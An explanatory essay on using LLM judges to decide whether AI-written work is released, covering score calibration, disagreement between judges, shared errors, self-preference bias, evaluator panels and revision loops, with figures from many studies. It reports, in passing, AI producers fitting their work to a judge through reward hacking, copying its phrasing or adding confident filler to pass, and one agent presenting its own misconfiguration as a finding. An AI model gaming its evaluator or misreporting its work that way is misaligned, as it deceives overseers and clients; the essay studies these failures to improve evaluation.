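*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example of how an evaluator can rank work perfectly and still make the wrong release decisions. An experienced paralegal and an LLM judge each score five AI-drafted case summaries from 1 to 9, where 7 means usable without edits.

| Summary | Paralegal's score | Usable? | Judge's score | Usable? |
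|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No | 1 | No |
| B | 6 | No | 2 | No |
| C | 7 | Yes | 3 | No |
| D | 8 | Yes | 4 | No |
| E | 9 | Yes | 5 | No |

The AI judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the paralegal. But a law firm that released only summaries scoring 7 or more would release three if it used the paralegal's scores and none if it used the AI judge's.

The judge's score is always the paralegal's score minus 4. A cut-off of 7 on the judge's scale therefore corresponds to 11 on the paralegal's, which doesn't exist. If the firm lowered the judge's cut-off to 3, the two would make identical decisions. More generally, if x is a person's score and the judge gives

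x′ = ax + b

with a greater than 0, the order never changes, whatever a and b are. The order therefore can't reveal them. To find the right cut-off, the firm needs some scores or decisions from a person.

A cut-off that works for one kind of task may not work for another. Lyu and Thompson found pairs of tasks, including one pair with a civil engineering task and a psychology teaching task, where a judge ranked the responses within each task correctly but gave the higher average score to the task that workers had scored lower. A firm that sells both market reports and legal summaries may need a separate cut-off for each.

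The researchers measured how common the problem is using 45,796 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. The raters were US workers who said they had experience in the relevant occupation. Each imagined how a manager would view the response and scored it on the same nine-point scale. The researchers then compared the workers' scores on 4,501 responses set aside for testing with scores from 33 LLM judge configurations, which varied in model, prompt and training.

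All 33 judge configurations ranked responses better than chance. When a worker had scored two responses to the same task differently, the median configuration put them in the same order 63% of the time, counting ties as half, and 25 configurations reached at least 60%. The rankings contained real but shallow information. The best judge reached 66%, while a simple statistical model that looked only at which words a response contained, trained on other workers' ratings, reached 64%.

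Workers rated 61.1% of the responses usable without edits. The AI judges' figures ranged from 3.0%, for Claude Opus 4.7, to 97.9%, for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly every response the same score. The median was 43.9%. Opus and one specially trained model ranked responses almost equally well, at 59.5% and 59.6%, but the trained model accepted about 90% of them.

The prompt could matter as much as the model. The trained model accepted about 90% of responses when it scored them one at a time. When the researchers gave it worked examples and asked it to score all the responses to a task together, it ranked them better but accepted only 51%, and its average scores for whole tasks and occupations were less like the workers' averages. Comparing responses seems to help a judge choose the best one but make its scores less informative about whether any is good enough.

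A model can give nearly the same average score as workers and still reach different verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points higher than workers on average, yet it accepted 78.4% of the responses. Its scores were clustered near the cut-off, so a small difference in score changed the verdict on many responses.

These results should affect how a firm chooses an AI judge. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly picked a judge using half of the test tasks and tried it on the other half. When they picked the judge that ranked work best, its acceptance rate differed from the workers' by an average of 10.5 percentage points. When they picked the judge whose acceptance rate had been closest to the workers', the average difference fell to 5.8 points, and ranking accuracy dropped by only 1.8 points.

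The workers are not a perfect standard. Only one worker rated each response, so when a judge disagrees, there is no way to tell which of them is mistaken. Random differences between workers would also lower the judges' ranking scores. A strict judge may also be right, since survey participants may accept work that a paying client would send back. But the judges all scored the same responses, so 3% and 98% can't both be right, however reliable the workers are.

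The direction of the error is also hard to predict. In this study, 29 of the 33 configurations gave lower scores on average than workers did, whereas the Center for AI Safety's evaluator accepted far more than people did. A firm therefore can't assume that its evaluator is too generous and raise the cut-off.

### Changing the judge

If scores measured only the quality of the work, competent judges would give the same work similar scores. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TraderBench* by having three different models judge the same set of GPT-5.2 answers to financial tasks. The scores below are out of 100.

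| Section | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge retrieval | 78.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 28.8 |
| Analytical reasoning | 81.7 | 87.3 | 68.3 | 19.0 |
| Options trading | 58.8 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 6.4 |
| Cryptocurrency trading | 47.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 0.3 |

With a cut-off of 70, the retrieval answers would pass under one judge and fail clearly under the other two. The cryptocurrency section's score barely changed because it comes from simulated trading results, such as returns and losses, rather than a judge's opinion. Scores for the options answers also varied little, perhaps because a judge can verify the numbers in them.

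Gemini was the most generous judge of retrieval and GPT-5.2 of reasoning, so a single correction for a "lenient" judge would have made some sections worse. The test was small, with 18 retrieval tasks and one run. It had no expert scores for comparison, so it shows that the judges disagreed but not which was right.

AI judges with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors, so they could pose very different risks to a client. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 exam questions, along with AI answers and the correct answers. On average, the judges classified 96.5% of the AI answers correctly. But the share of their errors that were false passes changed by up to 56.1 percentage points when the researchers switched models, and by 28.9 points when they made the prompt more detailed. The accuracy figure may be somewhat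 too high, because the researchers counted a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on it.

Firms sometimes test an evaluator by running it twice to see whether it gives the same verdict. This test can't show whether the verdicts are correct, because an evaluator that passed every report would also give the same verdict every time. Many evaluators do well on it. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the evaluator gave the same label in all three runs on 553 of 556 rubric items.

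Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found less extreme cases of judges consistently making the same mistakes. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on three general benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability score, 0.992 out of 1. Yet when it saw every pair of answers in both orders, it favored the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge with no position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable and had a smaller bias of the same kind.

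Norman and colleagues also warn against quoting raw agreement. On MT-Bench, they report that 85% agreement with people corresponded to a κ of only about 0.48. Chance alone can't explain the gap, since 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78 if three verdicts were equally common. Part of the difference probably arises because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie. On JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively better answer, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 95.6% agreement and a κ of 0.875. But only some of the strongest judges did well on every benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench. A firm that picks an evaluator from a public ranking may therefore be relying on results from a task unlike its own.

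*FinProBench* (2026) used four models to grade financial deliverables, and they agreed with one another on 89.5% of criteria (κ = 0.76). This suggests that the criteria are clear enough for different models to apply in the same way. A financial analyst might still disagree with the models' verdicts, since all four could be making the same mistake.

### Which figure a release decision needs

A good ranking is enough for comparing producer agents or drafts, but not for deciding whether to release a report. The quality of the ranking still limits how well any cut-off can work. If an evaluator often scores defective reports above sound ones, a low cut-off will let many defective reports through and a high one will stop many sound ones. A firm should therefore reject an evaluator that ranks badly.

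An acceptance rate is closer to what the firm needs, because it reveals whether the cut-off is too strict or too generous overall. It can still be exactly right by accident. Suppose that 900 of the research firm's 1,000 reports are sound. If the evaluator passes 850 of the sound reports and 50 of the 100 defective ones, it passes 900 in total. The acceptance rate is perfect, yet half of the defective reports reach clients. The rate comes out right whenever

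αd = (1 − s)(1 − d)

that is, whenever the number of false passes equals the number of false fails. The Center for AI Safety's agent met this condition approximately on the four earlier models, because the researchers had set its threshold to make the totals match. That did not establish that it was accepting the right projects.

Lyu and Thompson found the same limitation when they tried to correct their judges. Fitting the judges' scores to workers' acceptance decisions reduced the error in the overall acceptance rate to at most 0.1 percentage points, but a constant prediction that ignored the judge could do equally well. After a similar correction, the best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings.

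Agreement is measured report by report, so errors cannot cancel out in this way. In the example above, the evaluator made 100 errors and its agreement was 90%. An evaluator that rejected 100 sound reports and passed no defective ones would also have 90% agreement, but a client would much prefer that evaluator.

For a release decision, the firm therefore needs the sensitivity s and the false-pass rate α at the cut-off it uses. It has to measure them on finished reports, because good results on single criteria can add up to poor results on a whole report. The reports should also come from the current producer agent, since the Center's evaluator had a much higher false-pass rate on newer models. To measure both rates, the firm could have analysts decide whether they would release each report in a sample before they see the evaluator's verdict.

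The firm also has to decide whose verdict counts as correct. This hardly matters for a total or a citation, where any competent analyst should reach the same answer. But two experienced analysts may disagree about whether a report's analysis is good enough for a client, and the evaluator's measured error rates will depend on which of them the firm treats as right.

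## Why do the two agents miss the same errors?

Suppose a heat pump subsidy for Polish homeowners has ended, but the research firm's producer agent writes that they can still claim it. The evaluator might miss the error because both models learned from similar training text that the subsidy exists. It might run on the same model as the producer and judge that model's work too leniently. Or both agents might have read the same outdated web page, or a client's brief that wrongly lists the subsidy as current.

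The firm needs to know which of these happened because the remedies differ. Running the evaluator on another company's model may remove the favouritism and some of the false beliefs, but it won't prevent errors that come from the web page. To tell a false belief from favouritism, the firm can put the same wrong sentence into reports by several models. The evaluator probably has the fact wrong if it accepts the sentence in every report, and is favouring its own model if it accepts the sentence only in that model's reports.

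### Shared false beliefs

Two models have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Random picks would match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

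Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones too. The firm still has a problem, since both its agents could make the same tempting error.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

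Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Under this method, a wrong answer passes whenever the judge would have given the same one. The false-pass rate is therefore

α = P(judge wrong | producer wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

If the judge gets half of the producer's missed questions wrong too, and the two match on 60% of those, α is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. With random matching it would be 0.17. (The half is an invented figure.)

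The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. Shared mistakes alone can make a judge look biased towards models from its own company. Favouritism can't explain any of this, since the method only compares one answer with another.

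Besides comparing a report with what it would have written, a real evaluator can follow the argument and notice an error it would have made itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how well a model can do this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions, for example by reversing a condition in code. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the answers, with and without feedback about the error. Gemini also judged pairs of revisions written by a smaller model, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the planted error.

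Gemini chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time when it had repaired the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. So a judge is worse at spotting errors it can't fix, but still often spots them. The research firm's evaluator has a harder job than Gemini did, because it sees only one report, with no corrected version to compare it with.

### Self-preference

*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output, or its model family's, more than it overrates other models' output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked for this bias in pass-or-fail grading of single criteria. They had twelve models from five families produce answers and then grade one another's answers.

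One of their experiments used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each of 5,685 software tests became a criterion, and the judge had to decide from the code whether the code would pass that test. Running the code gives the true answer, so whether a criterion is met is not a matter of taste.

Let O(J, G) be the share of producer G's failed criteria that judge J wrongly passes. This is the false-pass rate α, counted by criterion and for one producer at a time. The self-preference ratio is

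R(J) = O(J, J) / mean of O(J, G) over unrelated models G

The mean leaves out other models in J's family. A ratio of 1 means that the judge evaluates its own work no more generously than work from models outside its family.

A judge that passes 40% of failed criteria, both in its own work and in other models' work, has a ratio of 1. It shows no self-preference but is a poor checker. A judge that passes 2% of its own failures and 1% of other models' has a ratio of 2, yet the firm would be much safer with it.

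The table gives the results for seven of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also had by far the highest ratio. To see how both can be true, suppose a judge grades twelve models, including itself, on 1,000 criteria each.

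| Whose work | Failed criteria | Share wrongly passed | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Eleven unrelated models' | 3,300 | 1% | 33 |
| Total | 3,400 | 1.6% | 53 |

The ratio is 20, but 53 errors in 12,000 verdicts is an error rate of only 0.4%. If the judge makes no false fails, its accuracy is 99.6%. The judge's own failures are too few to affect the total much.

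We can't tell from a ratio of 20 what share of GPT-5's own failures it passed, since rates of 1% and 0.05% would give the same ratio. But GPT-5 can't have passed more than 100% of its own failures, so on average it passed at most 1/20.15, or about 5%, of unrelated models' failures.

If the firm in this example tested the judge on work from all twelve models, it would measure a false-pass rate of 1.6%. But if its producer agent ran on the same model as the judge, the false-pass rate on that agent's work would be 20%.

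GPT-5 also writes better code than most of the other models, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to see. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the work by how accurately all twelve judges had graded it. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the groups that contained its failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain its high ratio.

This check does not rule out shared mistakes. A model that misreads a programming problem when it writes the code may misread it the same way when it grades the code, without favouring its own output. However, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference among models that were better at recognising their own output, which suggests that some of the effect is favouritism, though twelve models are too few to be sure.

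The ratio also depends heavily on the task. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a margin of error that included 1. Only two of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1.

The researchers then used HealthBench, which grades medical conversations on criteria that include matters such as tone. It has no objectively correct verdicts, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges. After they subtracted each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B had raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. The other ten judges shifted their own scores by less, and five of them lowered theirs slightly. On average, the twelve judges raised their own scores by 1.4 points.

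Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and on those that describe a fault to avoid. It was weaker on criteria about following instructions. The research firm should therefore worry more about a criterion such as "the summary suits a board of directors" than about one such as "every figure has a citation".

### How much does the family matter?

Self-preference doesn't always change a decision. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had four judges score conversations by 25 customer-service agents running on 14 models from six providers. A largely rule-based check of the final database state determined whether each agent had done what the customer needed.

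Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents that ran on Claude models 0.75 points too high on a seven-point scale, taking GPT-5.5 as the comparison:

(Opus − GPT-5.5, on Claude agents) − (Opus − GPT-5.5, on other agents) = 0.75

GPT-5.5 marked all the agents about 0.8 points lower than Opus did. The subtraction removes that general difference, but it doesn't identify which judge is at fault. The result would be the same if GPT-5.5 marked Claude agents too harshly or favoured the GPT agents among the others.

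Even so, Opus's ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their actual success. The agents differed so much in ability that a small bonus barely affected the order. But such a bonus could easily affect a pass-or-fail decision, as Bodhwani and colleagues warn. With a cut-off of 5, an agent that deserves 4.5 and receives 5.25 would pass.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human raters on answers in Indian languages. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer rated it no differently from other judges, to within 0.035 standard deviations. The test covered only two families of answer-writers, Sarvam and Qwen, so it is weak evidence about GPT or Claude. It does show that a firm can't assume an evaluator favours models from its own family, though the firm can't assume the opposite either.

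### The same brief, the same source

Two unrelated models will make the same error if both rely on the same bad document. If a client's brief gives last year's sales in dollars but labels them euros, a producer agent may use the wrong currency throughout the report, and an evaluator that checks the report against the brief will find that every figure matches. The rubric, which the agents also share, can be wrong too.

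The producer agent may also create the faulty source itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on the research group Epoch AI's own work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An evaluator that compared the write-up with the results file would find 22% in both places. To catch the mistake, it would have to open the settings or ask why so many answers were blank.

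People make this kind of error as well. In GAUGE, three people rated how satisfying 150 of the conversations were. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so their ratings did not predict success. In the larger set of conversations, an LLM judge that saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls did better. The failure rate was 20% among the conversations it accepted, compared with 40.2% overall. The rate was 32.7% among conversations that a model rated as satisfying without seeing the goal or the tool calls. Part of the difference between the two judges may come from the question, since only one of them was asked to consider whether the agent had solved the problem.

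Fresh evidence also helped in a study of 936 AI agents doing scientific research. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. For the research firm, an evaluator that looks up Polish sales figures itself may be more useful than a second model reading the same spreadsheet.

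### What a second evaluator adds

In the earlier example, 100 of the research firm's 1,000 monthly reports contain a material error, and the evaluator passes 20 of those 100. That figure already includes the errors the evaluator shares with the producer agent.

Suppose the firm adds a second evaluator with the same error rates and releases a report only if both pass it. If their errors are independent, the second passes 20% of the 20 defective reports that get past the first, which leaves 4. But if it repeats 70% of the first one's false passes, 14 get through. In general, the number of defective reports released is

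D × α₁ × β

where D is the number of defective reports, α₁ is the first evaluator's false-pass rate and β is the share of its false passes that the second repeats.

| | One evaluator | Two, independent errors | Two, 70% repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective reports released | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| Sound reports released | 855 | 812 | 812 |
| Defective share of released reports | 2.3% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
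| Defective reports on which both agree | n/a | 68 | 88 |

If the two evaluators wrongly reject sound reports independently of each other, as assumed in the table, the firm loses about 43 more sound reports whichever second evaluator it adds. It also stops 16 more defective reports if the second evaluator's misses are independent of the first's, but only 6 if the second also misses 70% of the defective reports that the first missed.

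The pair with correlated errors agrees on 88 of the 100 defective reports, compared with 68 for the other pair. A firm that chose its second evaluator because it often agreed with the first would therefore pick the less useful one.

Adding more evaluators may not help. Suppose a share b of defects is invisible to every available model, and each evaluator independently misses a share a of the rest. If n evaluators must all pass a report, the share of defective reports that get through is

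b + (1 − b)aⁿ

With b = 0.135 and a = 0.075, one evaluator lets through 20 of every 100 defective reports and two together let through 14, as in the table. A third lowers this only to about 13.54, and no number of evaluators can bring it below 13.5. Real errors won't divide so neatly into visible and invisible, but the more the evaluators have in common, the sooner adding another stops helping.

### Which remedies help?

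The easiest option is to run the evaluator in a fresh session, without the producer agent's reasoning, but it is still the same model with the same training. Pombal and colleagues' judges worked this way. Each verdict came from a separate request containing only the conversation and the criterion, yet GPT-5's ratio still reached 20. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval either.

Using a judge from a different model family prevents it from favouring its own family, but leaves most of the mistakes the models share in place. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same company picked the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after adjustment for accuracy and other similarities. The average rate of such agreement across all pairs was 42% on one leaderboard and 60% on the other, so changing company removes only a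 small part of the overlap.

Models from different companies may also share a bias toward AI-written work. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports an experiment by Gary King and Steven Worthington, who paired human reviews of scholarly papers with reviews by Claude Opus. GPT-5.5 judged the pairs and preferred Claude's review in every one. Three former journal editors, who saw only ten of the pairs, preferred Claude's review 87% of the time. The AI reviews may well have been better, and ten pairs are too few to tell whether GPT-5.5 was biased toward them.

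The evidence for panels is better. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of judges from five families on IFEval, accuracy rose or stayed the same and self-preference fell, though it didn't disappear. Including good judges mattered more than including different families. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) puts more weight on having judges from different companies, and reports that adding judges that agree poorly with the rest can make a panel less reliable. Its design never lets a judge score models from its own family, so it rules out same-family preference without measuring how much that preference matters.

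Apartsin and Aperstein also offer a way to give less weight to judges that often disagree with the panel. This removes a judge that answers at random, which is useful when nobody knows the right answers. But it would also give less weight to a judge that was the only one to catch a certain kind of error.

Averaging doesn't help when the judges are wrong about the same cases. In GAUGE, the best judge preferred the less successful agent in 27 of 87 close comparisons, and the average of all four judges was also wrong in 27. Declining to rank agents whose scores were too close cut the error rate from 31% to about 15% on the remaining comparisons. The research firm may find a panel's uncertainty more useful than its average score, because the uncertainty shows which reports to check again.

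Requiring every judge to approve a report catches more defects than a majority vote, but it also rejects more sound reports. If five judges each approve 95% of sound reports, and their errors are independent, all five will approve only 77% (0.95⁵).

A more capable judge can help only if its extra capability covers the producer agent's weak points. By Kim and colleagues' measure, a stronger judge correctly answers more of the questions the producer agent missed, but when it gets one wrong, it is more likely to give the same wrong answer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

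Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on cases that Gemini 3 Flash had been able to fix only with feedback. The stronger model preferred the corrected answer 54.6% of the time, about as often as Flash did. That rose to 80.9% when the revisions came from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. So the stronger judge was good at catching a weak model's errors but had trouble with those of a capable model from its own family. Ties counted as misses, which lowers both figures somewhat.

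On this evidence, the best judge is still a strong model, ideally one from another family with access to sources that the producer agent did not supply. Despite its ratio of 20, GPT-5 passed at most about 5% of unrelated models' failed tests. The firm also has to measure how many of its producer agent's errors the judge passes.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Judges can agree because they are all right or because they all make the same mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five judges from five companies with three human raters on 1,182 answers. The figures below are correlations between pairs of raters.

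| Criterion | Judge and judge | Person and person | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but a judge agreed with a person only 58% as well as another person did. Agreement among judges is therefore not enough to show that a judge could replace a human rater. On task quality, which asked whether an answer met verifiable requirements, a judge agreed with a person 88% as well as another person did.

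Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the judges' scores to see whether a larger panel would come closer to people's ratings. They express the results as angles, which convert to correlations by

r = cos θ

On task quality, one judge had a correlation of 0.49 with the average of two human raters. Two judges together reached 0.57, slightly better than a third person's 0.55. On linguistic acceptability, one judge reached 0.25 and five together reached 0.38. The researchers project that an unlimited number of such judges would reach 0.40, still below a third person's 0.43. For hallucinations, the projection was 0.43, almost equal to a third person's 0.44.

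If three evaluator models all pass one of the research firm's reports, a client might still find it unacceptable. To find out, the firm needs some verdicts from people who know what that client expects.

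## What happens when work is revised until the evaluator passes it?

When a report fails, the evaluator usually returns comments, the producer agent revises the report and resubmits it, and the firm releases it once it passes.

Anthropic's Outcomes feature runs this loop automatically. After each draft, the grader explains which criteria the draft met and missed, and the writer agent revises it. The default limit is three rounds, which developers can raise to as many as 20. If no draft passes within the limit, the loop ends without a pass.

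Nowicki and Bhat's brief on electric-car charging took three rounds and 13 minutes, and no person had to read the first two drafts. The first draft gave no figure for demand charges, the fees for peak power use, and cited a news article for a company's loss. The writer added the figure in its first revision. For the loss, it cited the press release, which the grader rejected, and then found the official filing.

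### What revision improves

Specific comments help a producer fix mistakes it would otherwise leave in. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of them without feedback and 95.6% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, feedback raised the rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. But the feedback came from the model that had planted the errors, so it was more reliable than an evaluator's comments would be.

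In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the full cycle of review and revision on research papers. A reviewer agent accepted papers that averaged at least 6 out of 10. It rejected 22 papers written by another agent, and a model revised them using the reviews. Human annotators then checked the reviewer's criticisms against the revised text. They set aside 56 criticisms that no rewriting could have resolved, and found that the revisions had improved the papers on 81 (47%) of the other 174.

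*MaRGen* (2025) is closer to the research firm's business, since its agents write market research reports. Its reports reached a perfect score for clarity and layout within four rounds, and the later versions looked clearly better on a brief human inspection. The researchers noted that the reviewer agent might also have raised its scores simply by treating revisions as improvements. In *HLER* (2026), which used a similar loop for economics papers, the reviewer agent's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10, with clarity gaining 2.1 points and novelty only 0.3.

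Revision can also damage sound work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when a check-and-fix loop is worthwhile. In the notation used here, it is

d(1 − α)r > (1 − d)(1 − s)h

where d is the share of defective reports, r is the chance that the producer repairs a defect the evaluator has caught, and h is the chance that a needless revision spoils a sound report. The research firm has d = 0.1, α = 0.2 and s = 0.95. If r is 0.6, the loop repairs 48 of every 1,000 reports. It can't spoil more than 45, because the evaluator wrongly rejects only 45 sound ones. The loop therefore comes out ahead even if every needless revision ruins a report.

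### A defect that revision can't fix

In the earlier example of the client's sales file that wouldn't open, the producer agent estimated the missing quarter without saying so. It could fix the report by disclosing the gap, but rewriting the report around the estimate would not supply the missing sales figures.

Suppose the evaluator has a 20% chance of passing such a report. If its errors are independent from one submission to the next, the chance of at least one pass in k submissions is

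1 − 0.8ᵏ

If it always repeats its first verdict, the chance stays at 20%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models the ground between these cases by giving each defect its own false-pass rate. Some defects fool the evaluator almost every time and others almost never. The rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, so the average rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation between two verdicts on the same defect is 1 / (a + b + 1). Han studies answers that must pass every one of several checks, but the same model gives the chance of passing at least once:

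1 − [b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1) / (a + b + k − 1)]

The middle column below uses an average rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, which gives a ≈ 0.47 and b ≈ 1.87.

| Submissions | Same verdict every time | Correlation of 0.3 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 39% | 49% |
| 5 | 20% | 48% | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 70% | 99% |

Han uses 0.3 as an illustration and has not measured the correlation on real models.

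If the producer resubmitted the same text, most evaluators would probably be close to the first column. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran the same comparisons 50 times each on two small OpenAI models. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, but the median was only 4% to 6%, and on about a third of the questions the verdict never changed. The answers being compared were also closely matched, which makes verdicts more likely to change.

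New wording alone can change the verdict on a revised report. When Li and colleagues had a model reword 40% of the text in human-written papers while keeping the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the pass mark. In *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting raised an AI reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers. No people reviewed the edited versions, so some may actually have been better.

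Real loops therefore probably fall between the first and last columns, and closer to the last when the producer rewrites a lot. They could even exceed the last column, because the producer revises in response to the evaluator's objections. If the evaluator flags the quarterly figure as unsourced, the producer might add a confident paragraph about its "estimation method", which would make the next submission more likely to pass.

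In Li and colleagues' simulation, the reviewer agent had accepted all of the agent-written papers by the third round, even though the agent that wrote them had never run the experiments they described. The researchers had it predict the results instead, because running experiments took too long and the models' coding ability was limited.

### What the loop does to the firm's month

Suppose the research firm allows three submissions. Its producer agent repairs 60 of the 100 defective reports as soon as the evaluator rejects them, but it can't repair the other 40. Suppose also that needless revisions do no harm and that the evaluator's errors are independent.

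| Report passes on | Sound | Defective | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First submission | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Second submission | 88 | 6 | 7% |
| Third submission | 4 | 5 | 54% |
| Total released | 948 | 32 | 3.2% |

The totals are rounded separately. With the loop, the firm has 93 more sound reports to sell than with a single check, but it sends clients about 12 more defective ones. If verdicts on the unrepairable reports had a correlation of 0.3, it would send about 7 more rather than 12.

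More than half of the reports that pass on the third submission are defective. By then almost all the sound and repairable reports have already passed, so the producer can't fix most of those left.

### Work fitted to the evaluator

The calculation assumes that the evaluator's error rates stay the same, but they may change if the firm trains the producer agent on the evaluator's verdicts or keeps rewriting the producer's prompt to raise the pass rate. The producer's work can then acquire features that the evaluator rewards but the client doesn't value, and a false-pass rate measured beforehand is no longer accurate.

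In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, rewarding it for each criterion that an LLM judge passed. They also had three stronger models grade the answers on the same rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the scores it gave rose sharply while the stronger models' scores levelled off. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly passed at each stage, all three stronger models rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. Often the answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or GPT-4o-mini credited a claim that the answer had only implied.

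A better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept that share between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend, but it could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubrics still preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

The stronger models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but they are not human experts. An earlier experiment, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), compared an evaluator's scores with human ratings. One model wrote and revised essays, and the same model with a different prompt scored them. The evaluator's scores drifted away from those people gave on the same criteria, although nobody had trained the model on the evaluator's scores.

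*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes firms' production systems that automatically rewrote prompts to pass a judge's evaluation and ended up copying the judge's phrasing. Fixed rules contained the problem because they don't respond to phrasing. Text inside a deliverable can also influence the evaluator directly, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Training on a rubric doesn't always go wrong. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges from other model families rated the answers without seeing the rubric, and the trained model still scored higher. The gains were small, for instance from 0.743 to 0.755 on a 0-to-1 scale.

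### Averaging several judges

A firm might hope that a producer can't fit its work to several judges at once. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how far this works. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality of the report plus an error c that all the judges share and an error u of its own. If the errors are independent of each other and u is equally variable for every judge, the average of J judges has an error variance of

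Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Averaging scores from more judges reduces the errors that differ between judges, but not the errors they share. If every judge overrates reports with polished charts, their average score for those reports will also be too high, and a producer that keeps trying new versions can take advantage of that.

Disagreement between the judges depends only on u, so the firm can't use it to detect c. Cleverer analysis of the scores won't help either, because if every judge gives polished reports an extra point, the scores are the same as if polished reports really were a point better. To tell the difference, the firm needs evidence from outside the panel, such as an analyst's verdict or a recalculated total.

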